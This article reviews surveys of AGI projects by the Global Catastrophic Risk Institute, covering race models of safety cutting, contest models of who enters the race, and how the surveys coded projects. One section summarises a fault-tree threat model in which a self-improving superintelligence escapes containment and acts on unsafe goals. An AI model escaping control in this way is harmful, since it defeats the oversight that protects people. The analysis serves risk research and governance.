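# Surveys of AGI projects as a tool of governance, and what a stated intention to build AGI predicts

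## What a survey of AGI projects is

A survey of AGI projects is a systematic list of the groups that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It records who runs each project, which country it works from, how large it is and what its leaders say it is for. The compilers use published material such as project websites, research papers and press articles, rather than questionnaires. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation concerned with threats to civilisation as a whole, published the two main surveys of this kind, in 2017 and 2020. The surveys are meant to help people who want to influence how AGI gets built, because they need to know who is building it.

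### The terms

GCRI uses "AGI" to mean AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, much as a human mind does. Narrow AI works only within one field or set of tasks. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) illustrate the difference with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They say it might also have beaten him at a few basic tasks such as multiplication, but at nothing else.

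According to Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated in February 2026), AI research began with the goal of building thinking machines but drifted towards special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem proved so hard. The term AGI took hold with a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited and published in 2006. About 40 researchers came to a workshop that year, and a conference series followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Many of these people used AGI to mean what AI had originally meant, and to distinguish it from the other work that had come to be called AI. Large companies adopted the term later, and most people now encounter it in connection with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

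There is no agreed test for AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) compares AI companies' own definitions. OpenAI's is "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft describes a common view that the AI must match human performance at all tasks. A system that could do most paid office work, and little else, might count as AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under the one Microsoft describes. None of the three definitions specifies whether the machine has to match the best human at each task, an average one or one picked at random. So people who agree about what current models can do still disagree about whether AGI already exists.

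Researchers, like companies, differ in what they mean by "general". Wang explains that some take it to mean able to solve every problem that humans can solve, which makes large language models look like the right approach. Others take it to mean able to solve every problem that a computer could solve in principle. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, fits this second reading, although it is uncomputable and so no computer can run it. Wang's own project at Temple University, NARS, aims at a system that can at least attempt any problem it can represent, given limited knowledge and time. GCRI's 2020 list includes OpenAI, AIXI and NARS, so a count of AGI projects is a count of groups with related aims, not all of which are trying to build the same thing.

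Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence. Deep Blue does not qualify because it outperformed people only at chess. A system that outperformed the best scientists, negotiators and engineers at their own work would qualify. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that an AI can be general without being highly sophisticated, though most writers who use the term AGI mean something very capable. One much-discussed route to superintelligence starts with a more modest system that repeatedly improves its own design. GCRI does not exclude projects that are openly trying to build superintelligence or human-level AI.

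An AGI project is an organised effort to build AGI, whether or not it belongs to an institution. Examples include Google's DeepMind, NARS, and He4o, a Chinese project hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Every survey needs an inclusion rule to decide which projects to list. Fitzgerald and colleagues include a project if it identifies itself as an AGI project, or if it does research towards something that counts as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. They exclude teams that make only safety mechanisms or hardware that an AGI might one day use.

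That rule leaves some room for the compilers' judgement, but for much of the field, inclusion depends on what a group says about itself. A declared intention is a project's public statement that it aims to build AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on the regulation of advanced AI, cites as examples OpenAI's Charter, Google DeepMind's description of itself, and press coverage of Mark Zuckerberg's adoption of AGI as a goal. Such statements matter most for groups that work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, because GCRI left these groups out in 2020 unless they explicitly said that they were trying to build AGI. Two laboratories doing the same kind of work could therefore be classified differently if only one had stated that aim.

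Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, define "AGI labs" as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, and also count Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. Including them is sensible, but it means judging those two companies by what they do instead of by their stated goal.

### Projects, opinions and designs

The word "survey" causes some confusion, because the better-known surveys about AGI are opinion polls, which ask experts what they believe, most often about dates. Seth Baum, GCRI's executive director, ran one before he began listing projects. He and two co-authors questioned 21 people who attended the 2009 AGI conference. *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), from the research group AI Impacts, gives 2040 as the median date by which they saw an even chance of a machine passing the Turing test, which requires conversing so well that a judge cannot tell the machine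 from a person. Later polls were larger. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe one that Müller and Bostrom put to 550 people and another in which Grace and colleagues collected 352 answers. By 2023 an AI Impacts poll had reached nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Some polls cover other subjects. Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts which safety practices AGI labs ought to follow.

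A survey of AGI projects has to name the projects, whereas a poll collects answers from people whose names don't matter. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), for example, reprints an older questionnaire for invited researchers that promised to anonymise their answers. A project survey without names would be useless. It also needs to be more complete than a poll. A pollster can generalise from a fair sample of researchers, so one missing professor doesn't change the result, but a project missing from the survey may be the one that succeeds. A project survey doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive, as a poll might, but a regulator can use it to find out whom to contact.

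Reviews of the field treat expert polls and surveys of projects separately. Everitt and colleagues discuss the polls under predictions of AGI's arrival and call Baum's 2017 survey an "inventory" of projects, which is perhaps a better word than "survey". *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise puts expert polls under timelines. It puts the mapping of active AGI programmes under a separate heading, which covers who is likely to develop advanced AI and whose decisions governance would therefore have to influence.

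GCRI's surveys also differ from older technical surveys of AGI designs. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite eleven of these, dating from 2007 to 2016. Many dealt with cognitive architectures, which are models of how the parts of a mind, such as memory, attention and reasoning, fit together. They were written to assess how each system worked, what progress its builders had made and how promising the approach was. A selection of noteworthy examples is enough for that, and arguably better than a full list.

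Wang still maintains a selection of this kind, with rules that suit a reader comparing designs but not a government. A project must be clearly oriented towards AGI, which rules out IBM's quiz-playing Watson and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. It must still be very active, and it must have published plenty of technical detail. Wang leaves out many recent projects because they haven't published enough. All large language models share a single entry, under ChatGPT, because they are much alike at this level of description. A government would need a separate entry for each company that trains these models, because the companies have different owners, are subject to different courts and make their own decisions about safety. It might be most interested in a secretive start-up with no publications, which would be of no use to someone comparing designs.

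*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list AGI projects for use in ethics, risk and policy work, and it found 45. Announcing it in GCRI's November newsletter, Baum complained that research on AGI risk had been "largely disconnected" from actual AGI work. McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy joined Baum for the 2020 edition, which used a wider search and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Both editions aim to cover every active project and record the same seven attributes, including the type of institution, any military connections and the project's engagement with safety.

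### From a list to a policy

Lists like these can lead readers to treat the groups that intend to build AGI as the most likely to build it, and so to direct policy at them. Baum offers the 2017 findings as "a guide for policy and other action". Fitzgerald and colleagues want surveys to cover the full range of projects so that, for example, policymakers know which jurisdictions a public policy on AGI should include.

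Fitzgerald and colleagues write that all the projects they list have the potential to be AGI or to contribute to its development. The policy depends on a much stronger claim, that the listed projects are more likely to build AGI than unlisted ones. If unlisted groups were just as likely to succeed, a regulator using the list would do no better than one who picked names at random from the AI industry.

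The chain can fail at three links. One is the list of projects, which may be incomplete. GCRI searched open sources, mainly in English, and presents its totals as lower bounds. Its first survey listed 45 projects, but when the team looked again in 2020 with better methods, it found 70 that had been active in 2017. A survey also cannot list companies that have not been founded yet, and *Advanced AI Governance* includes future leading laboratories that nobody yet knows of among the firms that may matter.

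Some groups also declare an aim that they are not seriously pursuing. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that stated a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and counted them separately. Other groups may aim to build AGI without saying so, which is harder to detect in a survey of published statements. Even sincere declarations can be incomplete. Few of the corporate projects named profit as a goal, though presumably many sought it.

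Intention may also fail to predict success. Even if the list were complete and everyone on it honest, the groups that meant to build AGI might lack the capacity to do it, which depends on talent, money, computing power, management and a technical approach that works. Fitzgerald and colleagues regard capacity as arguably more important than size, but much of the relevant information is not public, and experts disagree about which approaches are viable. They therefore use size as a rough proxy and warn that it may mislead. The largest projects on their list had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest, so projects with the same intention have very unequal chances of success.

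Conversely, a group could reach AGI without having announced it as a goal. A company might train ever larger networks to improve its search engine or advertising and find that the result could do nearly everything else as well. This was plausible in 2020, and Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning already showed some generality and that some people expected it to extend to AGI. They excluded the undeclared deep-learning groups largely because there were too many to examine individually. That is a fair reason for a small research team, but it means the survey cannot itself show whether groups that declared an intention had better prospects than those that did not.

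*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, another review from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that target a proxy that does not track, or no longer tracks, what the rule-makers care about. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded that threshold, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade. A declared intention to build AGI is also a proxy. It is easy to observe and stands in for the chance that a given group will build AGI, which is very hard to observe.

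The three failures call for different remedies. A wider search, in more languages, will lengthen an incomplete list, and inspectors with access to a company's staff and computers might expose a false declaration. Neither would help if the people who set out to build AGI turned out to be no more likely than others to build it. The only real evidence on that question is what the listed and unlisted groups went on to do.

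## Why it matters who is trying to build AGI, and how many

People who want a list of AGI projects often have a race in mind. If several groups are trying to build the same powerful technology, and the first to finish takes most of the reward, each has a reason to save time by skimping on safety. The danger would depend partly on how many groups there are, how evenly matched they are and how badly each wants to stop the others from winning. Fitzgerald and colleagues give this as a reason for recording the number of projects, their goals and their sizes, and they rely on the same short piece of game theory for all three.

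### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's precautions. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

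Suppose a strong team has a capability of 0.8 and takes moderate precautions, with s = 0.4, so its score is 0.4. A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 can beat it by taking almost no precautions, since with s = 0.05 it scores 0.45. The weaker team's AI has a 95% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 60% if the stronger team had finished first. The stronger team knows this could happen and may cut its own precautions to prevent it.

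How far teams cut precautions depends on what they want. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is the team's "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The other important number is μ (mu). Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so skill mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by taking risks when μ is low.

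Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices that no team would gain by abandoning on its own) under three assumptions about what the teams know.

In the first case no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so every team chooses the same s. A team that lowers s by a tiny ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Lowering s also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the real situation in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

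In the second case each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams are more careful. The chance of disaster is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) while μ is below en − e + 1. Above that point the chance is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ), which falls quickly as μ grows.

In the third case every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and only the gap between the best two, Δ, matters. The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, again capped at 1, because at that level the runner-up gains nothing by trying to overtake. In the example above the gap is 0.3, so at full enmity the strong team lowers its safety to 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. At half that enmity it sets its safety at 0.6. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e, and (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) − μ/(e(n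 + 1)) + 1 otherwise.

The most capable team wins in all three equilibria. The weaker team in the example never builds its dangerous AI, but the threat that it might is enough to make the winner less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues show the risks for two and five teams as graphs. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | e = 1, μ = 1: two teams | five teams | e = 0.5, μ = 1: two teams | five teams | e = 1, μ = 4: two teams | five teams |
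|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own only | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Nobody has measured e or μ, so these numbers are useful for the direction of the effects, not as forecasts. Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every case shown, while lower enmity and a greater role for skill make it less likely.

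More teams mean more risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If skill matters enough, this outweighs the extra competition. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

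### How well the race model fits real projects

The total from a survey is probably a poor value for n. Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are spread evenly, so a newcomer is as likely as anyone else to be the best, but real projects are probably far more unequal. Ten more two-person projects would hardly affect the gap between the leader and the runner-up. A regulator who accepted the third version of the model would learn more from a good estimate of that gap than from a complete count of projects.

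The model's payoffs also imply that a disaster hurts every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That is reasonable for human extinction, but a lesser accident might ruin only the firm that caused it. A firm facing that risk would have more reason to be careful than the model assumes.

The finding that teams are safest when they know least is a weaker objection to publishing a list of rivals than it seems, because the safest case requires teams to be ignorant even of their own capability, and a survey doesn't affect that. A fairer comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. In that comparison, disclosure makes no difference when enmity (e) and μ are both 1. It raises the two-team risk from 8% to 23% when μ is 4, and lowers it from 56% to 42% when e is 0.5. GCRI's surveys also reveal little about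 capability. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach any agreement.

The 2013 model has one round, in which each team picks its safety level. Economists have since built models in which firms choose how fast to develop AI. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety work and research on stronger models. More research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the labs share. Gan sets the risk at 75% for three labs, a figure taken from a published scenario. In the model, the risk is then 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. It rises because each extra lab is one more rival to take the prize from, and because each lab takes account of a smaller share of the danger that its own speed creates. The risk stops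 rising at four labs only because they already put 95% of their computing power into research, the most that Gan allows.

These figures depend on how the danger grows with the number of labs. Gan's main version divides a given amount of danger among all the labs, however many there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount, labs may do less research as their number rises, but the total risk still goes up in the cases Gan calculates. Gan also assumes that every added lab has the same technology and computing power as the others, so the result applies to the number of companies on the level of OpenAI or Anthropic, not to hobby projects on GitHub.

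Gan also finds that a lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. This may be the simplest reason to want a complete list of developers, since a government cannot apply a rule to one it does not know about.

Evenly matched rivals need not always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment and face a shared risk of disaster once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Evenly matched firms can both pause if they are only slightly past that threshold, but they race if they are far past it. Racing at full speed throughout can also be an equilibrium, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms could. According to Gan, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in a two-firm race of this kind. This is a reason to want more disclosure, which is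 in tension with the 2013 result.

The number of AGI projects could matter even without a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the 2013 model and then GCRI's count of 72 projects, noting that several of these dismissed safety concerns. They worry that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. If each of five capable teams had an independent 5% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one was reckless would be 23%. With 72 teams, it would be over 97%. But the second figure holds only if all 72 could build a superintelligence, which is very unlikely, and the count was six years old when Rendall and colleagues used it.

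### Who would bother to enter

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, try to explain it. They treat the race as an all-pay contest, in which everyone pays to take part but only the winner gets the prize. With two teams, the first team's chance of winning is

p₁ = a₁x₁ / (b₁ + x₁ + x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are what the two teams spend. The highest chance that the first team could ever have, given its technology and knowledge, is a₁. The difficulty of the research is b₁, and it keeps the team's chance below a₁ even when it has no rival. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of spending costs the team c₁. (This c is a cost and has nothing to do with the capability c in the earlier model.)

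Naudé and Dimitri first assume that each team wants the best possible chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. Team 1's expected profit is p₁ − c₁x₁, which is at least zero when x₁ + x₂ is no more than a₁/c₁ − b₁. They call this limit the team's competition coefficient, ρ₁ (rho). Each team keeps spending until the two teams' total spending reaches its ρ. If one team's ρ is higher, that team pushes the total past the other's break-even point, and the other does best to spend nothing.

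For example, suppose both teams have c = 0.1 and b = 1, with a = 0.5 for the leader and 0.4 for the runner-up. The leader's ρ is 4 and the runner-up's is 3. The leader spends 4 units and has a 40% chance of success, which exactly covers its costs. Any spending by the runner-up would lose money on average, so it stays out. By the same reasoning, with any number of teams, only those with the highest ρ spend anything, so several can take part only if they are tied.

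A leader that wants profit behaves differently. It stops spending when another unit would cost more than it was worth, which happens well before its profit falls to zero. In the example, a profit-seeking leader with no rival would spend only about 1.2 units. That leaves room for a runner-up that still cares only about winning, and the two settle at 0.8 units for the leader and 2.2 for the runner-up. The weaker team now has a 22% chance of success, and the stronger team has 10%. (Naudé and Dimitri reverse this at one point, writing that a leader set on success brings in more competitors, but their proof and their conclusion both support the version given here.)

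This is a second reason why the goals of AGI projects matter. In the 2013 model, they matter because teams with different goals may fear each other's success. In this model, the leader's goals affect who else is in the race and who is likely to win. Unfortunately, the goal that matters most here is profit, and companies rarely state it.

### Few contenders and long lists

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that there are unlikely ever to be very many competitors, and they estimate that there were about half a dozen serious contenders in 2018. GCRI listed 45 projects in 2017 and 72 in 2020.

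Part of the explanation is that Naudé and Dimitri based "half a dozen" on patent data rather than on their equations, which, taken literally, predict a single entrant unless there is a perfect tie or the leader puts profit first. They looked at American patent applications in machine learning, where Amazon, IBM and Google were dominant, and allowed for Chinese firms such as Tencent and Alibaba. Their guess was sensible, since Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence in September 2026, and five developers (there are others, in China for instance) is much closer to half a dozen than to one or 72.

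The two counts also measure different things. A competitor in the contest model has compared its chances with the leader's and decided that the prize justifies the spending. A project on GCRI's list only has to be working towards AGI, and it may have good reasons to continue with no real hope of finishing first. An academic group may want to understand intelligence and have a grant that covers its costs, and a small company may be able to sell what it builds along the way. Naudé and Dimitri consider a second prize of this sort, but in their version it raises every team's spending and still leaves the race to the team with the highest ρ.

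Some teams may also disagree about who is ahead. The contest model requires each team to know its rivals' prospects as well as its own, but a small team with an unusual design may think its prospects are far better than outsiders believe. It will usually be wrong, but if it is right, a list of the half-dozen biggest spenders would omit a team that matters.

For policymakers using the race models, the smaller number is the relevant one, because those models describe teams close enough to threaten each other. The long list is more relevant to the worry about a single reckless developer, although only the capable projects on it matter. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that policymakers may do better to concentrate on the larger projects. This is a reasonable first step, but size is a poor stand-in for ρ. Two of the four largest projects in their 2020 survey were academic brain-research projects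 in Lausanne.

### Where new projects enter a risk analysis

A count can also be used in a more conventional risk analysis. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. The disaster goes at the top. Below it are the events that could lead to it, joined by AND where all of them have to happen and by OR where one is enough.

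Barrett and Baum's tree has six conditions, all of which must hold for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Somebody creates the "seed AI" that starts this process.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

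AGI projects affect the second condition, that somebody creates a seed AI. Any one of several routes would be enough. They include AGI, an AI that is good at AI research and little else, and a partial or complete copy of the human brain. More projects on any of these routes make success more likely. Catastrophe requires all six conditions, so doubling the probability of this one would double the probability of catastrophe if the probabilities of the other five stayed the same.

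In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), Barrett and Baum explain how to put numbers into such a tree. One example input is the rate at which new entities arise that would try to create superintelligence if they had the resources. This input suits a survey of declared intentions well because it separates wanting to build superintelligence from being able to.

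GCRI's surveys allow a rough estimate of this rate, at least for AGI projects. Of the 72 projects active in 2020, 57 had been active in 2017, so about 15 had started in between, or five a year. If projects start at random times, 15 in three years is consistent with a true rate of about three to eight a year. Including projects that started and closed between the two dates, or that the surveys missed, would raise the estimate.

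But the rate of new projects is not much use without the chance that each will succeed. Suppose that five start each year and that 1% of them would eventually build a superintelligence. The chance that at least one project started over ten years would succeed is then 39%. With a success rate of 0.1%, it would be about 5%. No survey provides the success rate, which matters far more than whether three or eight projects start each year.

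The main objection to the whole fault tree is the lack of such numbers. Barrett and Baum do not try to quantify the tree, because many of the inputs are so uncertain, and offer it as a guide to what to watch and where to intervene. They expect expert judgement to fill many of the gaps, but warn that experts have a poor record of predicting progress in AI. The tree also includes a route in which AGI emerges from a network of simpler AIs, in which case there may be no project to count.

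### What each survey question is for

The seven attributes in GCRI's surveys, and the total number of projects, could each inform a different policy.

| What the survey records | What it could help to decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Whether to encourage mergers, and how many parties an agreement needs | Most projects may have no chance of success |
| Type of institution | Whether to work through university review boards or company regulation | Secret projects escape both |
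| Country | Whether national law is enough or a treaty is necessary | Work can move to unregulated countries |
| Goals | Where to build trust between rivals | Stated goals may leave out profit |
| Engagement with safety | Which projects to press or help on safety | Experts disagree about which measures work |
| Open-source code | Whether to encourage or restrict publication | Theories disagree about the effect |
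| Military connections | Whether to pursue arms control | Much military research is secret |
| Size | Which projects to deal with first | Size is a rough guide to capability |

The number of projects affects both how hard they race and how easily they could cooperate. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite research on collective action which found that small groups often do better when members need to monitor each other, and large groups when the task needs more resources. An agreement to slow down depends mostly on monitoring, so a small group should find it easier. A large group might be better at funding shared safety research.

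A project's institution and country determine who has authority over it. A university can set up a board to review risky AI research, much as it already reviews experiments on people, but that board has no authority over a private company. Barrett and Baum note that a board in one country may also be unable to review work in another. Jurisdiction also limits Naudé and Dimitri's proposal to tax less safe AGI more heavily. In their model, a high enough tax drives even the leading team out of the race (in the example above, anything over 80% of the prize), but only a government with jurisdiction over that team can collect it.

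The theories disagree most about openness. Fitzgerald and colleagues report that Nick Bostrom argued open-source AGI would make the race closer by giving everyone the same code, while Ben Goertzel preferred it to development by large corporations. In Gan's model, complete openness ends the race. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan calls this an ideal. Real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too. A survey that records only whether a project publishes code cannot resolve this disagreement, because the effect of openness in Gan's model depends on how much a lab publishes and how soon.

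Data on safety and military ties also matter because they show whom a government might need to persuade or restrain. Barrett and Baum discuss regulation backed by treaties, funding for safety research, and covert action by security agencies against risky projects. A regulator needs to know where projects are and what kind of institution runs them. A funder can support safety research without a full list, although it helps to know which projects might use the results. Covert action would depend on a list more than the other two policies would, but Barrett and Baum warn that it would give dangerous projects a reason to avoid detection. A later survey compiled from published information would then be likely to miss them.

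## How the 2017 and 2020 surveys were made and what they found

Making the surveys mostly meant reading. The compilers looked for groups that might be building AGI, decided which of them were, and then sorted what they had read about each one into categories, a step social scientists call "coding". The resulting totals depend on many small judgements about what somebody meant, and a few of the rules the compilers used had a large effect on the results.

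### Finding the projects

For the 2017 survey, Baum went through eleven technical surveys of AGI designs, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists of projects. He also searched Google and Google Scholar, drew on what he already knew, and followed up other groups that these sources mentioned. This method was almost certain to find a professor who published in the journal or spoke at the conference, but it could easily miss a start-up with three employees, a website and no papers.

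Fitzgerald and colleagues did most of their searching between June and September 2020. They repeated the first survey's methods, reading journal issues and proceedings published since then, and added three sources: Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies; GitHub; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They also sent a draft of the second survey to selected colleagues, because its readers could not make suggestions before it was published.

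The surveys counted a project as active if it had shown any activity within a three-year period, 2015–2017 for the first survey and 2018–2020 for the second. A paper, a blog post or a change to the website was enough. The project did not have to show progress towards AGI, since a group might do its research in private. A project that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in the 2020 survey. The 2020 total of 72 is therefore the number of projects active at some point in those three years, and fewer may have existed at any one time.

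The team worked out many dates from the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. If a website first appeared in 2018 but gave 2016 as the year the project began, they counted the project as active in both periods. This let them add projects to the 2017 list that nobody could have found in 2017.

### Deciding what counts as an AGI project

Each candidate went into one of five groups:

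- Active AGI projects, of which there were 72.
- Inactive AGI projects that had been active in 2015–2017, if the team had something new to record about them.
- Other notable projects. These 69 include 40 inactive projects, 29 that were not AGI and 15 that were not doing research and development, with some overlap.
- Projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little other sign of it, of which there were 39.
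- Projects not worth including.

To get into the first group, a project had to "either identify as AGI or conduct R&D" aimed at something that counts as "AGI, human-level intelligence, or superintelligence". Checking whether a group calls its work AGI is fairly easy, but deciding whether its research leads towards AGI is harder and depends on what the compilers think an AGI would look like. For example, ACT-R, led by John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University, is a theory of human cognition with software for simulating it. Its website describes it purely as academic research. The compilers presumably included it because a sufficiently complete model of human thought would be a general intelligence, but another compiler could reasonably have left it out.

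Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded groups that worked only on deep learning "unless they explicitly identify as trying to build AGI", partly because there were too many to examine one by one. Some experts also thought that AGI would need different kinds of algorithm. If the survey had included every group, deep learning groups would have far outnumbered the rest, and the main finding would have been how common deep learning was.

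The rule allowed projects at large technology companies, and the list includes Microsoft Research AI, Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab, Uber AI Labs and a Facebook project called CommAI. The team searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none. Google appears on the list only through DeepMind. The team left out Google Brain, the company's other big AI laboratory, because it concentrated on narrow AI, although they knew that it had done some AGI work with DeepMind. A regulator interested in Google would probably have wanted to know about both laboratories.

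### Turning a project into data

The team then coded each project's seven attributes. The rules below are those of 2020, which differ slightly from Baum's.

| Attribute | Possible codes | A rule that affects the results |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Academic, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation, none | Only formal partners count, not the employers of co-authors |
| Open-source code | Yes, on request, no | Any AGI-related code is enough for a "yes" |
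| Military connections | Yes, no, unspecified | Any link counts, but a "no" requires a statement from the project |
| Nationality | One lead country and any number of partners | The lead country is where the project's leaders work |
| Stated goals | Animal welfare, ecocentrism, humanitarianism, intellectualism, profit, transhumanism, unspecified | Only explicit statements by the project or its team count |
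| Engagement on safety | Active, moderate, dismissive, unspecified | Dedicated safety work makes a project "active" even if it dismisses other people's concerns |
| Size | Five bands, from about 5 full-time staff or fewer to about 50 or more | Funding, publications and achievements can move a project to another band |

"Intellectualism" here means building AGI for the sake of knowledge, including the achievement of building it. "Transhumanism" means building it for the benefit of advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself.

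AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), a project led by Kristinn Thórisson at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, illustrates how the coding worked. It clearly belongs on the list because one of its declared aims is to build "a practical AGI system". The survey team classified it as academic because of the university, listed Iceland as its lead country, and found no public code. It is one of only two projects with a definite "no" for military connections, because Thórisson criticises military AI in the institute's ethics policy.

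AERA's goals needed more interpretation. The ethics policy mentions advancing scientific understanding and using it for the good of humankind, so the team coded the goals as both intellectualism and humanitarianism. The policy also mentions the betterment of "life on Earth", which might suggest ecocentrism, but the team decided against that code because the rest of the text was about people and knowledge. The policy belongs to the institute, and the coding rules exclude statements by organisations related to a project, so a stricter coder might have dropped the humanitarian goal.

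AERA counts as active on safety because its members have written about how to keep an AGI safe while it improves itself. They argued that certain design principles would make this easy. An "active" code therefore shows only that a project has done some work on safety, not that it is worried. AERA is coded as small-medium, meaning roughly 5 to 15 full-time staff. The 2017 survey listed Switzerland as a partner country and the 2020 survey listed none, but only because the 2020 survey defined partners more narrowly.

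That definition greatly affects how some projects are classified. ACT-R's website lists 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries, but the survey records no partners for it because the website's list includes people who had moved on and the team could not confirm that any partnership was still active. Under a looser definition, ACT-R would have been classified as one of the most international projects in the survey instead of a purely American one.

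Fitzgerald and colleagues changed 46 of the data points recorded in 2017. They changed 22 because the project itself had changed, 18 because the coding method had changed, and 6 to correct errors or oversights. More than half of the changes therefore don't reflect changes in the projects, and comparing the two surveys as published would be misleading. To avoid this, the team recoded the 2017 list under the new rules before making any comparisons.

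### How much the field grew

Only 33 of Baum's 45 projects were still active in 2020. The new list of 72 added 39 others, of which 24 had already been active in 2017 and 15 had started since. Adding those 24 and BasicAI, a small project that had been active in 2017 but not since, to the original 45 gives a corrected 2017 total of at least 70. On these figures, the field grew by two projects in three years, whereas the uncorrected counts give an increase of 27.

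Nearly all the apparent growth between the surveys came from better searching. Of the 39 projects added in the second survey, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub, and one from a reader of the first survey. Without these 26, the second survey would have listed 46 projects, one more than the first. Another new source would probably have turned up more projects.

The projects that Baum missed were mostly very small, as a comparison of the original 2017 list with the corrected one shows:

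| Size | On the original 2017 list | On the corrected 2017 list | Share found at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13 | 28 | 46% |
| Small-medium | 12 | 21 | 57% |
| Medium | 14 | 15 | 93% |
| Medium-large | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| All | 45 | 70 | 64% |

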